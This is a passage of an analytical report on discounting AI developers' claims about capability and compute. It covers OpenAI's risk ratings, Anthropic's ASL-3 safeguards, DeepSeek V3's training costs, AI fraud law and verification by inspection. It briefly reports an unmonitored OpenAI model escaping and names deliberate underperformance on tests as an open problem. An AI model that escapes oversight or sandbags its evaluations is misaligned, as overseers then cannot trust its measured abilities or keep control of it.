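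Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. If that is true, OpenAI made an honest mistake that also saved it money, since monitoring is expensive. People tend to look harder for mistakes in results that cost them money than in results that save it, so a company can rate its models too low on average even if everyone there is honest.

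OpenAI's treatment of Astra is evidence against a general habit of low ratings. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws instead of using that doubt to dismiss the score. Astra did far better than Sol on the new test and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. OpenAI then rated Astra Critical despite the cost. By that time, though, the Hugging Face incident had drawn much attention to OpenAI's ratings, and security customers could also take a Critical rating as a sign that the model was powerful.

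### Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had faced a similar choice in May 2025, before it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for models that could help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic released Opus 4 under these safeguards while saying it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company had found them unnecessary for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. In a longer report, Anthropic explained that it could no longer rule out the need because Opus 4 had done clearly better on the most important tests.

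The safeguards were a burden. Anthropic added filters that needed a moderate amount of extra computing and could block legitimate questions. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft.

Anthropic's policy made it harder to avoid the stricter safeguards with a low test result. It required them for any model that the company had not shown to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so weak or incomplete tests would not have exempted Opus 4. But Anthropic wrote the policy and decided what counted as sufficiently far, so less cautious managers could have reached a different conclusion from the same tests.

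Anthropic also gained practice with safeguards it expected to need soon, and the announcement may have persuaded some customers that Opus 4 was unusually powerful. Critics complained that its Mythos warning a year later had the same effect. With Opus 4, however, Anthropic claimed only that it didn't know, which neither overstated nor understated the model's abilities.

### DeepSeek's bill for V3

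Developers can also understate what went into a model. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, which it described as comparable to leading American models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) measures the computing in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour, and assumes that a chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
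| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later refinement | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |

DeepSeek said it used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which would need about 57 days for all three stages.

DeepSeek disclosed that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The table also omits staff costs, chip purchases and the cost of building the DeepSeek R1-series model used in the last stage. If DeepSeek had spent four GPU-hours on experiments for every hour in the table, total computing would have cost about $28 million at the same rental rate.

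The narrow figure is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate that a model of V3's design needs about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.788 million. The estimate relies on DeepSeek's own description of V3, so it can confirm that the company's figures are consistent but not how many hours the chips actually ran. The same formulas give 2.9 × 10^24 calculations, less than a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek would have had to omit more than two thirds of the compute to hide a model above the threshold.

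### How a narrow figure became a broad one

In January 2025, news reports said that a leading AI model had cost about $6 million to build. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) compares this to mistaking the price of one component for the price of the whole product. It estimates that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it, had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a family that includes the H800, and that total spending on servers was about $1.6 billion.

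That is almost 290 times the figure for V3, but it overstates V3's cost. The chips were also used for the hedge fund's trading, for answering users' requests and for training other models, and DeepSeek could keep using them after V3 was finished. The full cost of developing V3 lies between the two numbers, but outsiders don't know where.

DeepSeek's wording made the misreading easier. Its summary gives the GPU-hours needed for V3's "full training", but the exclusions are not listed until the introduction. Readers also made their own mistakes, in both directions. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, the Hopper model that US rules barred from China. heise's *DeepSeek* suggests that he may have confused the H100 with the whole Hopper family, since the estimate by Patel and colleagues included only about 10,000 H100s. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the think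 tank CSIS, told a congressional subcommittee that $5.576 million covered only the main training run and left out later refinement (Allen, in *DeepSeek*), but DeepSeek's table includes both.

The $5.576 million figure was still circulating in February 2026, when *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, listed it in a column headed "Cost (USD)". *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper by the developers of another open model, reports how many days the work took, because a price based on GPU-hours for the main run leaves out the repeated experiments and tests around it.

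Understating the inputs makes a developer look more efficient than it is. Suppose two developers build equally good models. The first spends $10 million on its final training run and $50 million on research, while the second spends $20 million and $80 million. The first is twice as efficient if we compare final runs and about 1.7 times as efficient if we compare totals. But if we compare the first developer's final run with the second developer's total, the first seems ten times as efficient.

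Allen criticises people who make this kind of comparison by setting V3's $5 million against the hundreds of millions that American companies need. Patel and colleagues say that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much. Some of that difference came from V3's release six months later. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by three quarters every year, so V3 should have needed about half as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After allowing for that, DeepSeek would still be two to three times more efficient.

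### What outsiders could learn about the chips

DeepSeek also had a legal reason to be careful about which chips it named. American export rules limited both a chip's processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to have slower connections than the H100 but the same processing power, and could legally sell it to China until October 2023. It could never legally sell the H100 there. Allen points out that if DeepSeek had trained on H100s, it would have had an incentive to hide this.

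A University of Virginia group examined DeepSeek's claim in April 2025. It found no technical evidence that the company had evaded the export controls, and calculated that DeepSeek's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on H800s. It could not confirm that DeepSeek had used 2,048 of them. According to the group's paper, *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), researchers could buy the same chips, rebuild the software and measure the speed, but this would be slow and expensive, and success would show only that the claim was possible. The group thought a company's electricity use, materials and staffing might reveal more.

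Allen cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who noticed that many of the technical improvements in DeepSeek's V3 are especially useful on chips with slow connections. This is good evidence that DeepSeek had many H800s, but not that it had no other chips. The Virginia group also thought DeepSeek had probably trained V3 on answers from a stronger model, such as one of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. If so, V3 benefited from work that another company had paid for.

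DeepSeek's paper on its next model, R1, did not report any compute. Patel and colleagues think the company left the number out because it would have revealed more chips than DeepSeek's public image suggested. That is possible, but companies also keep such numbers from competitors. According to the same analysts, DeepSeek advertised jobs with unlimited access to tens of thousands of chips. This doesn't contradict the claim that one training run used 2,048 chips, but someone who read only the V3 report would have imagined a much smaller company.

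### Huawei's modest founder

Export controls can give companies a reason to understate their plans as well as their current capabilities. Allen's industry sources told him that two Chinese chip companies, SiEn and Pensun, had promised American suppliers that they would use the suppliers' equipment only to make older kinds of chip, and had denied any link to Huawei. They later sold surplus equipment to SMIC, which makes Huawei's advanced AI chips. They may have meant the promise when they made it, but they could not have bought the equipment so easily if they had announced more ambitious plans.

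On 10 June 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the Chinese Communist Party's official newspaper that the United States was exaggerating his company's achievements. "Huawei is not that great," he said, and suggested that its chips were still a generation behind American ones. Lim (2025) notes in *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls* that American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in London that day, and that some export controls may have been open to negotiation.

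Ren also said that Chinese companies could keep up by combining several chips in one package, and that the controls would not stop China's progress. Both parts of his message favoured lighter controls, because Washington would have little to fear from a weak Huawei and little to gain from controls that don't work.

Two days later Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025. On production, at least, he was not exaggerating Huawei's strength. But he had his own reason to prefer a low number, since it suggested that the controls he ran were working.

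Allen, a former Defense Department official, had told Congress that SMIC expected to process 50,000 silicon wafers a month on its advanced production line by the end of 2025. If all of them went to Huawei's AI chips, they would yield millions of chips a year, at least ten times Kessler's figure. But this was an upper limit that assumed a production rate SMIC had not yet reached. Allen thought it unlikely that SMIC would make that many, because Huawei also needed the line for phones and other products, and SMIC had other customers. Treating his upper limit as a forecast would repeat the mistake people made with the 500 Soviet missiles.

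Ren's admission that Huawei's chips were behind is more believable than its timing suggests. The admission could have put off customers, who could compare the chips for themselves, and Allen had separately reported that poor software left many Ascend chips underused. Ren's prediction that China would keep up despite the controls had much weaker support, because it depended on production methods that Huawei had not yet proven at scale.

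## Penalties, audits and inspections

A statement about AI capability is no longer cheap talk once somebody can punish the speaker for lying, because a dishonest developer then faces a larger penalty, on average, than an honest one making the same statement.

Let p be the chance that somebody catches and punishes a liar, F the penalty, and G the gain from being believed. Lying doesn't pay if

p × F > G.

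If a false claim would bring in $10 million and the chance of punishment is 30 percent, the penalty has to exceed about $33 million to deter it. Too large a penalty also deters true claims, because courts sometimes punish the innocent. Suppose a truthful developer would also gain $10 million from its claim and faces a 5 percent chance of wrongful punishment. With a penalty of $50 million, a liar would pay $15 million on average and a truthful developer $2.5 million, so only the truthful developer gains by making the claim. With a penalty of $300 million, the truthful developer would pay $15 million on average, so neither developer would make the claim.

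### What a $1 million fine can deter

California's SB 53 bans developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Lawmakers cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

Suppose a developer would have to spend $30 million on safeguards if it admitted that its model could help people make biological weapons. If it lies and is certain to pay the maximum fine of $1 million, it still saves $29 million. The original $10 million fine would not have deterred it either. If the state catches one such lie in ten, the fine has to exceed $300 million to deter the developer. The law's strictest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the largest fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for any of them.

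A developer caught lying can lose more than the fine. If a proven lie would also cost it $400 million in lost customers and lawsuits, a one-in-ten chance of exposure is enough to deter the lie. A small fine can therefore deter lying if the investigation behind it leads to larger losses, though this is less true of a company with little reputation to protect.

Several other American laws punish false claims about AI or require developers to report on it.

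| Law | Which misstatements it mainly covers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Securities law | Overstatement, and understatement that misleads investors | Securities regulators, prosecutors, investors who sue |
| Consumer protection law | Both, if they mislead customers | Federal Trade Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Understated dangers and overstated safeguards | State officials, largely from developers' own reports |
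| New York's RAISE Act | Understated dangers | State officials, largely from developers' own reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Understated dangers and overstated safeguards | Independent auditors, from 2028 |

### Claims to investors

A company that offers shares to the American public has to publish a prospectus. Buyers can sue the company over a false statement of an important fact in it, and honest error is no defence. This gives the company a reason to check its claims before making them. American law protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with suitable warnings, but this doesn't cover a company's first public offering.

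The advertising company Kubient claimed in its offering documents that its AI software prevented about 300 percent more advertising fraud than competing products. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that the company had analysed no actual data. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day.

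Penalties in the earliest AI cases were much lighter. In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over AI abilities they had advertised but did not have. They paid $225,000 and $175,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

A more serious case concerns Nate, a start-up whose shopping app supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any website. In *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), the SEC accuses Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, of raising more than $42 million through false statements about this technology. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the app automated "effectively zero percent" of purchases, and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines secretly completed orders by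 hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the automation figures by calling them a trade secret, and had staff handle investors' orders first so the app would seem to work smoothly. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

Repayment alone would not deter this kind of fraud, because a company that raises $42 million with a false claim can expect to profit unless it is certain to be caught. If the chance of detection is one in four, the total penalty has to exceed $168 million, which is more than most start-ups could pay. Prison can deter a founder whose company has no money left, and each of the two charges against Saniger carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

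A news exposé questioned Nate's claims before the company collapsed and prosecutors brought charges, as Holland & Knight (2025) note. It appeared in June 2022, almost three years before the charges. The case of the education company iLearningEngines was similar. An investment research firm accused it of inventing customers in August 2024, and its shares fell by more than half. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged two former executives in April 2026. The company marketed itself as an AI business, but the alleged lies were about its revenue, at least 90 percent of which prosecutors say was fabricated.

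The SEC has fewer people to look for false AI claims, having lost hundreds of enforcement staff in two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that SEC enforcement actions fell to 348 in the year to September 2026. These figures cover every kind of case, so the chance of punishment for false AI claims may not have fallen with them. The agency's enforcement director said in October that it was examining AI companies' disclosures (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). Private lawsuits add to the risk. Quinn Emanuel cites a count of 16 AI-related class actions by investors in 2025, up from seven in 2023.

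In all of these cases, the company allegedly lacked the technology, the data or the customers it described. A frontier developer that publishes only its five best benchmark scores has a working model and accurate numbers, so fraud would be much harder to prove. Investors could argue that leaving out the other scores misled them, but courts have given little guidance on when such arguments succeed. The earlier SEC cases against companies settled, and Saniger's would be the first about AI claims to test the agency's legal theories at trial.

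Securities law can also apply to understatement. Investors lose money if they sell shares too cheaply because a company hid good news, or if they buy shares without knowing about a serious danger. But companies seldom want a lower share price, so they are more likely to hide dangers than good news.

### Claims to customers and officials

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which include exaggerating what a product can do and hiding its dangers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later in October that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry could give officials the internal documents they need to tell deception from honest error, but it doesn't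 show that either company misled anybody.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally obtains an order against the practice and can seek fines if the company breaks the order, so a first-time offender may face little more than bad publicity and legal fees.

SB 53 covers a narrower range of claims. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without human supervision, or escapes control. The ban therefore doesn't cover a false boast about programming ability. A developer that exaggerated its model's dangers for publicity could in principle violate it, but this would be difficult to prove.

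The ban exempts statements a developer made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believes its model is safe after careless testing meets only the first condition, so it isn't exempt. The exemption leaves room for dispute when a company's own safety policy is vague, as in the disagreement over OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.3-Codex.

A reader's comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that a ban on false statements encourages developers to say nothing about catastrophic risk. This may be true of interviews and blog posts, but the law also requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send state officials confidential summaries about the risks of using models internally, normally every three months.

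Developers write these reports themselves. They have to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require an independent audit. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows only 72 hours. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted this difference before California passed its law. A shorter deadline gives a company less time to prepare a favourable account, but neither deadline does much about incidents the company fails to notice. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, the same as California's.

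Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits can make up for small fines by raising the chance of detection. If a lie is worth $30 million and officials would discover it 5 percent of the time, the penalty has to exceed $600 million to deter it. If auditors raise that chance to 50 percent, the penalty only has to exceed $60 million. This assumes that auditors see the relevant tests and are willing to report bad results about a company that may be paying them.

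### Why states seldom agree to inspections

No court can fine a government for lying about its AI systems. A rival can punish it by ending an agreement, but only if the rival discovers the lie. Admitting enough inspectors to make cheating obvious would save both sides the cost of an arms race, and neither would have to trust the other. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states don't do this because inspectors who can confirm compliance may also learn how to defeat the state they are inspecting.

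In their model, a state that has promised not to arm can secretly try to do so at a cost of k. In each period the attempt succeeds with probability λ, and if it fails, the rival detects it with probability τ. New weapons would leave the state better off by W than if the deal had simply collapsed. Success or detection ends the deal, which is worth at most S to the state. Leaving out a small allowance for delay, the rival can make the promise worth keeping if

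[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λW − k.

Suppose k is 1, S is 10, W is 30 and λ is 20 percent. The condition becomes 2 + 8τ ≥ 5, so the rival must detect at least 38 percent of failed attempts. Suppose also that an inspection that detects more than 60 percent would reveal so much about the state's defences that the rival would rather attack than keep the deal. Inspections that detect between 38 and 60 percent would then work. But if the state can arm faster, so that λ is 30 percent, the rival must detect at least 71 percent. That is above the 60 percent limit, so no level of inspection is both strict enough for the rival and safe enough for the state.

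The great powers' negotiations between the world wars fit this account. The powers limited large warships without inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could watch the work. They could not agree on limits for air forces, partly because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft. Inspections might have solved that problem, but British officials feared that inspectors would reveal what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and France might have stopped believing the promise if it had seen how few supplies Britain had.

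Coe and Vaynman offer another explanation for why Iraq obstructed inspectors before 2003. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspecting either could have helped the United States, which was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had already placed agents on inspection teams. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show that he and his officials discussed the danger among themselves, so it was not just an excuse for outsiders. Their further claim that the war would not have happened without this problem is harder to accept, since the United States might still have wanted to remove Saddam.

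States can sometimes redesign an inspection to reveal less. In the 1980s, while negotiating with the Soviet Union over intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

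### Inspecting AI

Large data centres are hard to hide, but their chips may serve customers one day and an intelligence agency the next. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute. They think states could after about five years of serious effort, even if developers learn to spread training across many small sites.

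Harack and colleagues describe one scheme that would put special monitoring hardware in data centres. The states involved would also share a data centre that each had checked, where they could run calculations on secret records without exposing the contents. The prospects for verifying AI-enabled weapons are much worse, because the weapons move around and armed forces don't want rivals to examine them. The researchers expect verification of these weapons to remain limited even after five years.

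Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, doubts that better technology will be enough. He imagines a deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. The monitoring records could also reveal how reliable a country's chips are, or how quickly it could turn them to military work. As AI gets better at drawing such conclusions, each state has more reason to restrict the records. Opponents can then cite the missing information to demand stricter inspections, which increases the fear of spying.

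Technical experts cannot decide how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful about an agreement not to build superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to have few ties to the rest of the economy. This is plausible for a secret government project at a dedicated site, but less so for a company that trains its most advanced models on the same chips it uses to serve customers.

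Compute is an imperfect guide to capability, so a rival that successfully monitored chips would still be unsure what a model trained on them could do. Harack and colleagues also list deliberate underperformance among the open problems in testing models. Inspectors are therefore likely to be better at checking claims about chips and training runs than claims about capability.

### Why better inspection can leave more doubt

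O'Neill's *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* shows that a better inspection system may give governments less clear answers, because it changes how often the other side cheats.

The following numbers are invented. Under the old system, half of all states cheat. Under the new one, only 5 percent dare to.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if a state cheats | 60% | 90% |
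| Alarm if it complies | 20% | 10% |
| States that cheat | 50% | 5% |
| Chance that an alarm means cheating | 75% | 32% |
| Undetected cheats per 100 states | 20 | 0.5 |

The new system works better, but an alarm is now more likely to be false than true. A government that judged the system by how often its alarms were true would go back to the old one. Under the new system, inspectors need a way to follow up an alarm, such as a second visit, before anybody ends the agreement. Likewise, if penalties deter most lies by companies, a larger share of the company claims that look false will be honest errors.

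### How inspection changes what people declare

A developer seeking investment has a reason to count every chip it owns or has ordered. If a treaty limits chips, the developer's government has a reason to count only those that clearly fall under the treaty. Suppose a developer has 80,000 chips, including 15,000 of an older type, and has ordered another 20,000. It can report a fleet of 100,000 to investors, while its government declares 65,000 to inspectors. Both figures are accurate if the developer's definition includes chips on order and the treaty's definition excludes the older type.

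If the government instead declares 100,000 chips to get a higher limit, inspectors can ask to see them all, and it will be 20,000 short. If it declares 65,000, it only has to keep the other 15,000 where inspectors don't look. Inspections of declared sites therefore expose overstatement more easily than understatement, so false declarations that go undetected are likely to be too low. A developer could also split one large training run among several companies or countries so that each part stays below the limit.

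A country's penalties for false claims can also help foreign governments that have no inspectors. A foreign government can't fine an American developer, but it can read the developer's prospectus, where false claims carry legal risks. Investors are more likely to sue over exaggerated capabilities than hidden ones, so the prospectus is better evidence that the developer can do what it claims than that it can do no more.

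## How to discount a claim

Discounting a claim means adjusting an estimate of a capability, and the uncertainty around it, to account for the claimant's reasons to misreport. The calculations are simple, but the results are rough because the inputs are judgements. The calculations are useful mainly because they make readers ask what the claimant would have said if the truth were different.

### Claims that are true or false

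A reader starts with a prior, the probability they would have given the claim before hearing it. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a developer's model can carry out a cyberattack without human help, and the developer then announces that it can. The reader estimates that 80 percent of developers with such a model would announce this, as would 40 percent of developers without one.

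Suppose that 30 of 100 similar developers have the model. Of those 30, 80 percent boast of having it, as do 40 percent of the 70 that lack it. That makes 24 true boasts and 28 false ones, so a boast should raise the reader's estimate that a developer has the model from 30 percent to about 46 percent. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is 80 divided by 40, or 2. If both groups were equally likely to boast, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate should stay at 30 percent.

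Now suppose the developer denies having the capability. If 70 percent of developers that have it would deny it, and 95 percent of those that don't have it would too, the likelihood ratio is about 0.74. The estimate falls only to 24 percent, because most developers with the capability would also deny having it.

The reader has to guess these percentages, so it helps to try others. The boast raises the estimate to 63 percent if only 20 percent of the developers without the model would boast, and to 36 percent if 60 percent would. A reader who can't choose between those figures should put the chance between 36 and 63 percent.

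### Claims with a number in them

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 75 on a 100-point test. The reader had expected about 50, with a spread of 10, meaning roughly a two-in-three chance that the true score was within 10 points of 50. Developers like this one exaggerate by 8 points on average, with a spread of 6. The reader's best estimate is

m + w(r − m − b),

where m is the score the reader expected, r is the reported score and b is the average exaggeration, or bias. The weight w shows how far the reader should move towards the corrected report:

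w = prior variance / (prior variance + bias variance).

A variance is the square of a spread, so w is 100/(100 + 36), or about 0.74, and the estimate is about 62.5. Subtracting 8 from 75 would give 67. The better estimate is lower because a developer that reports a surprisingly high score may have exaggerated more than most.

The remaining spread is 10 × √(1 − w), or about 5, so the true score probably lies between 57 and 68. If the reader knew the exaggeration exactly, w would be 1 and no spread would remain.

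A reader who doesn't know whether the developer wants to look strong or weak might use an average bias of 0 and a spread of 15. The weight then falls to about 0.31 and the estimate to 57.7, with a remaining spread of about 8. Instead of taking the report at face value, a reader who doesn't know the motive should adjust their estimate less and stay less certain of it.

The formula works best when the bias doesn't depend on the true score. It is useless for a vague claim such as "world-class", which only places a system within a broad range.

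### Why exaggeration survives when everyone expects it

Developers can have reason to exaggerate even when listeners subtract the usual exaggeration. Economists call this kind of behaviour signal jamming. Bengt Holmström explained it with a model of managers who work extra hard to seem talented, even though employers allow for the extra effort. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, fixed mathematical errors in Holmström's paper and found that the results were qualitatively the same.

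Suppose each point of perceived capability is worth $8 million to a developer, and exaggerating by b points costs it $b²/2 million in staff time and legal risk. The developer exaggerates by 8 points, because any further point would cost more than it earns. If its true score is 67, it reports 75. Listeners subtract 8 and recover the true score, so the developer has spent $32 million on an exaggeration that misleads no one.

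If the developer honestly reported 67, listeners would still subtract 8 and credit it with only 59. It would save $32 million but lose $64 million. An honest developer therefore loses money because others inflate their numbers, unless it can prove that it hasn't inflated its own, for example by letting an outside laboratory run the test.

The employers in Holmström's model know how much extra effort to expect. Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) instead studied company managers whose motives investors don't know. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues explain that these investors can't work out the bias and remove it, so it adds noise to the report. Nguyen's *Reporting Bias* (2015) sets out Fischer and Verrecchia's model, in which investors weight reports much as the reader above does.

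Greater uncertainty about motives makes each report less informative, but it can also reduce exaggeration, because listeners react less to reports. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) describes the reverse: when investors know more about managers' motives, they react more strongly to reports, which encourages bias. If readers in the earlier example learned each developer's motive exactly, they would give its report full weight, and the average exaggeration would rise from 8 points to about 11. They would still be better informed, because they could subtract all of the exaggeration. An increase in exaggeration therefore doesn't necessarily mean that listeners are learning less.

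In the model, speakers also have a reason to hide their motives. If everyone knows that a manager wants a high share price, exaggerating has downsides for him and no benefit on average, so he would be better off if he couldn't do it. Nguyen shows that being able to misreport benefits managers on average only if investors are unsure enough whether the managers want the price to rise or fall. A developer that speaks to both investors and regulators may benefit from the same kind of doubt about its motives.

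### Evidence that deserves more weight, or less

A statement against the claimant's interest deserves more weight. Suppose a developer denies being able to run a cyberattack while pitching its security services to investors. Perhaps 10 percent of developers with the capability would say this to investors, and 60 percent of those without it. The denial then lowers the estimated probability that the developer has the capability from 30 percent to about 7 percent. If almost every developer had a reason to make the same denial, it would lower the estimate only to 24 percent. The reader still has to check that the admission goes against the developer's interest, because a developer may admit a small weakness to make a large boast more believable.

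A second source adds weight only if it has its own evidence. Two independent boasts, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 4 and raise an estimate of 30 percent to 63 percent. If the second source only repeats the first, the estimate should stay at 46 percent, where the first boast put it, no matter how many newspapers print the claim. During the missile gap, separate agencies' estimates were less independent than they seemed because the agencies started from similar beliefs about Soviet aims.

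Reports on AI models often copy their comparison scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights and found that 22 took some or all of these scores from other reports. Only eight reran the competing models under one setup, and only eight included any test by a third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes recording who reported each score and whether anyone else reported it. That would help, but readers would still need to know whether the other party ran the test or copied the score.

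Intelligence agencies can lose track of their sources in the same way. Before the invasion of Iraq, American assessments of Iraqi biological weapons relied mainly on one informant, code-named Curveball. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, James Pavitt, a senior CIA official, told a commission that he knew of problems in handling Curveball but did not know that Curveball was the main source.

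Physical evidence can limit how much of a claim could be true, whatever the claimant's motives, which is why economists re-estimated Soviet output from counts of goods. Suppose a developer says it is running 100,000 chips at one site, and each needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. Together they would need 150 megawatts. If the power line can deliver only 60 megawatts, at most 40,000 chips can run at full power.

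The claimant's record is the best source for b and its spread. If a developer's last four announced scores were 1, 5, 11 and 15 points above what outsiders later measured, its average exaggeration was 8 points and the spread was about 6. With only four cases, the average could easily be off by 3 points, so a careful reader would use a spread of about 7. The outside scores may also be too low if the testers used a poor scaffold.

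It helps to track a source's accuracy separately for each kind of claim. The Beijing company Z.ai said that its GLM-5.2 model was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reproduced two of the company's benchmark results and agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding. But on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61. Z.ai had published no results for hacking, where CAISI found a large gap, with GLM-5.2 scoring 21 percent on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 scoring 38.

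CAISI found a similar pattern with DeepSeek V4. For both companies, a reader could reasonably assume a small bias in published scores and a larger one in comparisons with American models. These are only two cases, and the same agency, which has a stake in the results, checked both.

### Grading the source and the information

Intelligence services have a standard system for grading claims, the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses. An analyst gives the source a letter from A to E for how reliable it has been, and gives the information a number from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to be true. F and 6 mean that the analyst can't judge, which is different from a bad grade. The two grades are supposed to be independent, because a source's record doesn't determine whether a particular claim is true.

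People tend to merge the reliability and accuracy grades. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested 37 US Army captains and found that only about a quarter treated the grades as independent. Each officer converted grades into probabilities fairly consistently, but different officers gave the same grade very different probabilities. Samet also cites an army exercise in which 87 percent of the ratings were matching pairs such as A1 or B2. B2 alone made up 74 percent, so it did little to distinguish one report from another.

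He suggested replacing both grades with a single probability that the report is true. This would be clearer for someone who has to act on the report. But separate grades make it easier to revise the estimate if the source turns out to be better or worse than the analyst thought.

Merged grades can also lead readers to discount a claim twice. Suppose an analyst discounts the developer's 75 to 62.5 and passes that on without explanation. A colleague who takes 62.5 for the developer's own figure and applies the same formula will get about 53, close to what the estimate would be if the developer had said nothing. Analysts can prevent this by passing on the original claim along with their estimate.

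Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, writes that when people receive a report that is 80 percent likely to be accurate, they tend either to treat it as certain or to reject it completely. If a conclusion needs three such reports to be right, and their errors are unrelated, it has only a 51 percent chance of holding.

### The cost of too much suspicion

Ignoring every claim from an interested party also leads to mistakes. Heuer argues that once analysts assume deception, the assumption is "almost immune to disconfirmation", because they can make nearly any evidence fit it. People also find a well-organised plot a more satisfying explanation than a blunder or a coincidence.

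Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer, defected to the United States in 1964. James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief, and several colleagues believed that Nosenko and many other sources were part of a vast Soviet deception, which people in the agency called the "Monster Plot". Nosenko suggested recruiting two Soviet diplomats, and independent sources also indicated that they might be open to an approach. In an internal study released decades later, the CIA (2019) found that this confirmation weighed most heavily against the two men, because the doubters took it as a sign that Soviet intelligence was offering them as bait.

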